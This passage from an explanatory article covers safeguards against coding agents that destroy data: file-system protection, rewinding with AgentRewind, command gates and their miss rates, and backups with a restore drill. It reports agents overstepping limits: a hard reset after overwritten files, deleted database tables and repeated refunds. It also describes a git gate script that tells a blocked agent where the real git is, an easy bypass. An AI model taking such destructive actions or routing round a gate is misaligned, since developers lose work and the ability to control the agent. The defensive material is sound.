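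The protection did not interfere with simple file tasks. On 112 of them, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, so these figures don't show how much review a day's work would require.

YoloFS runs only on Linux, and it doesn't merge the agent's changes with edits other people have made in the meantime. It covers only files, so it can't restore a table the agent deleted from the live customer database.

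### AgentRewind, which returns the agent to an earlier point as well

An agent often makes a mistake worse by trying to repair it, as in the case where one responded to overwritten files with a hard reset. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent return to an earlier step instead. At each step, the system saves the conversation together with the files in the project folder. An agent that is stuck can list the earlier steps, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and conversation to that step and adds the note so that the agent can avoid the same mistake.

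In one test, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program repaired the six files by overwriting them. Without AgentRewind, the agent failed the task because the broken files it made as replacements didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs to the library and finished the task.

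GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 engineering tasks without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. It completed 78.0% when it started from scratch after each failure with a record of its earlier attempts. When the researchers restored only the conversation and left the files as they were, success fell to 43.9%, worse than without any rewinding. An agent evidently does worse when it remembers an earlier state of the project but works on a later one. A developer who rewinds a conversation without restoring the files creates the same mismatch.

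The study measures finished tasks, not recovered data, and AgentRewind leaves gaps that matter for the web shop. It doesn't save `.env` or other files that hold secrets, so a rewind won't bring back a deleted one. It copies `.git` and can restore it if it is in a subfolder of the project folder, but not if it is at the top level, as in the web shop and most other projects. In that case, a rewind returns files to their earlier contents, but any commit, reset or rebase by the agent stays in the history, and the developer has to undo it through the reflog. Only 6 of the 82 tasks included a repository, and only 2 of those had it at the top level, so the results provide little evidence about this situation.

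A rewind can't undo anything outside the project folder, such as a network request or a change to a database on a server. AgentRewind reads the steps before the chosen point from its log instead of running them again, so it doesn't resend any requests made in those steps. But the agent could still repeat something it did after that point, such as refunding 40 customers, unless it had left itself a note not to.

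### Stopping a command before it runs

A gate checks each command before it runs and can block it or ask the developer first. Many gates compare the command's text with a list of patterns, and some harnesses include more than a hundred of these rules. Like the harnesses' other text filters, the rules don't reliably identify what a command will do.

Zhang Yao's second suggestion, a script named `git` that the shell finds before the real program, shows the difficulty. The script blocks `reset`, `clean` and `rebase`, along with any command containing `--hard` or `--force`. It allows `git restore` and `git stash drop`, though both can discard work. It also allows every `git branch` command, including `git branch -D`, and doesn't block `git push -f`, the short form of `git push --force`. Yet it blocks a commit whose message merely mentions `--force`. When it blocks a command, it shows the agent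 a message that gives the location of the real git and suggests using it directly if necessary.

A newer kind of gate uses a decision model, an AI model that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 decision models and two general models. Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes a gate of this kind. The models judged invented but realistic agent actions against rules such as "this action discards uncommitted local changes", which covers hard resets, `git restore`, `git clean` and dropped stashes.

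The wording of the rules made a large difference. These are the results for Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for the product:

| | One-sentence rules | Rules with examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% | 4.8% |

On scenarios written later, the model detected 95.6% of hazards with the fuller rules and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions. It typically answered in about an eighth of a second and cost less than 50 cents per thousand checks.

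The percentages combine results for 23 rules. Beno gives no separate figures for discarding local changes, which accounts for only 36 of the 1,610 hazards in the main test. Other AI models wrote and labelled the test actions. An interruption rate of 4.8% would mean about ten needless questions in a session of 200 harmless commands, enough to make a developer less attentive. The rate could be lower in practice, because the test deliberately included harmless actions that look dangerous.

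A decision model interprets commands better than a list of patterns does, but in the main test it received only the proposed action and basic details such as the current folder. That is not enough to predict that `make clean` will run a script that deletes `shop.db`. The model's rules can also be wrong about git. When switching branches, git refuses to overwrite modified tracked files but silently overwrites ignored ones. The fuller version of the rule on local changes counts an ordinary branch switch as safe because it assumes git refuses for all modified files, so the developer could lose `.env` without the rule applying.

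Even a good gate will miss some hazardous actions, and it can't repair the damage they cause. With the fuller rules, the seven best models let 0.5% to 1.3% of hazardous actions through without any warning.

### Backups for what git leaves out

The web shop's `.env`, `shop.db` and live customer database still have no dependable copy. The developer can keep the passwords in a password manager, which makes `.env` quick to rebuild. The databases and the rest of the home directory need backups.

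Agents make three precautions more important than they used to be:

- **Keep the backup where the agent can't delete it.** An external disk that is always plugged in looks like any other folder to a shell command. PocketOS lost its backups with its database because the host kept both on the same volume. A better arrangement is a service that collects the files itself, or one whose login can add backups but not remove them.
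- **Keep older versions.** A folder that synchronises with another computer passes on a deletion as promptly as an edit. If the developer notices after three weeks that an agent emptied a table, last night's backup will contain the empty table.
- **Copy databases with their own tools.** If a program is writing to `shop.db` during an ordinary file copy, the copy may be unusable. SQLite has a `.backup` command for this, and larger databases have equivalents.

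A nightly backup can be almost a day old when the accident happens. Because the test orders took eight hours to type in, the developer may want to make an extra copy of them before each agent run, at the same time as the commit.

### A restore drill for the web shop

A backup can stop running without anyone noticing, as rikk3rt's did for a month. A recovery drill reveals such problems before a real loss. The developer copies the project, destroys parts of the copy one at a time, and records where each replacement came from and how long it took to restore.

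The copy needs some care, because it contains the same remote address and the same passwords as the original. A force-push from the copy would reach the real remote, and a program started in it could change the live customer database. The developer should therefore make a copy of the remote too and point the project at that:

```
$ cp -a shop shop-drill
$ git clone --mirror <address of the remote> shop-remote.git
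$ cd shop-drill
$ git remote set-url origin ../shop-remote.git
```

Next, the developer replaces the live database's password in the copied `.env` with one for a test database. The folder to copy is the original project, not an extra working tree, whose `.git` is only a small file that points back to the real repository. With the copy ready, the developer makes the usual commit before an agent run, pushes it and starts deleting:

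| Item | What to do in the drill | Where to restore it from | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cart.js` | Delete it | The last commit | It matches the original |
| `prices.js`, `checkout.js` and `notes.txt` | Delete all three | The commit made before the run | This morning's edits and the notes are there |
| `.env` | Delete it | The template and the password manager | The shop starts |
| `shop.db` | Delete it | The latest backup | The hand-typed test orders are there |
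| `.git` | Delete the folder | A fresh clone of the copied remote | No commits are missing |
| The whole project folder | Delete `shop-drill` | The copied remote and the backups | The shop starts and its tests pass |
| The remote | Force-push an older version of the main branch to a spare repository with the same protection rules, using the agent's login | Nothing, if the host refuses the push | The branch has not moved |
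| The live customer database | Leave it alone and load its latest backup into a second database | The hosting company's backup | The date of the newest order |

The developer can use these times to decide what to fix first. If restoring `cart.js` takes ten seconds but restoring `.env` takes three hours because one password exists only in an old email, the developer should move that password before starting another agent. If the newest order in the restored customer database is a week old, the shop would lose a week of orders in a real accident, however often the developer commits.
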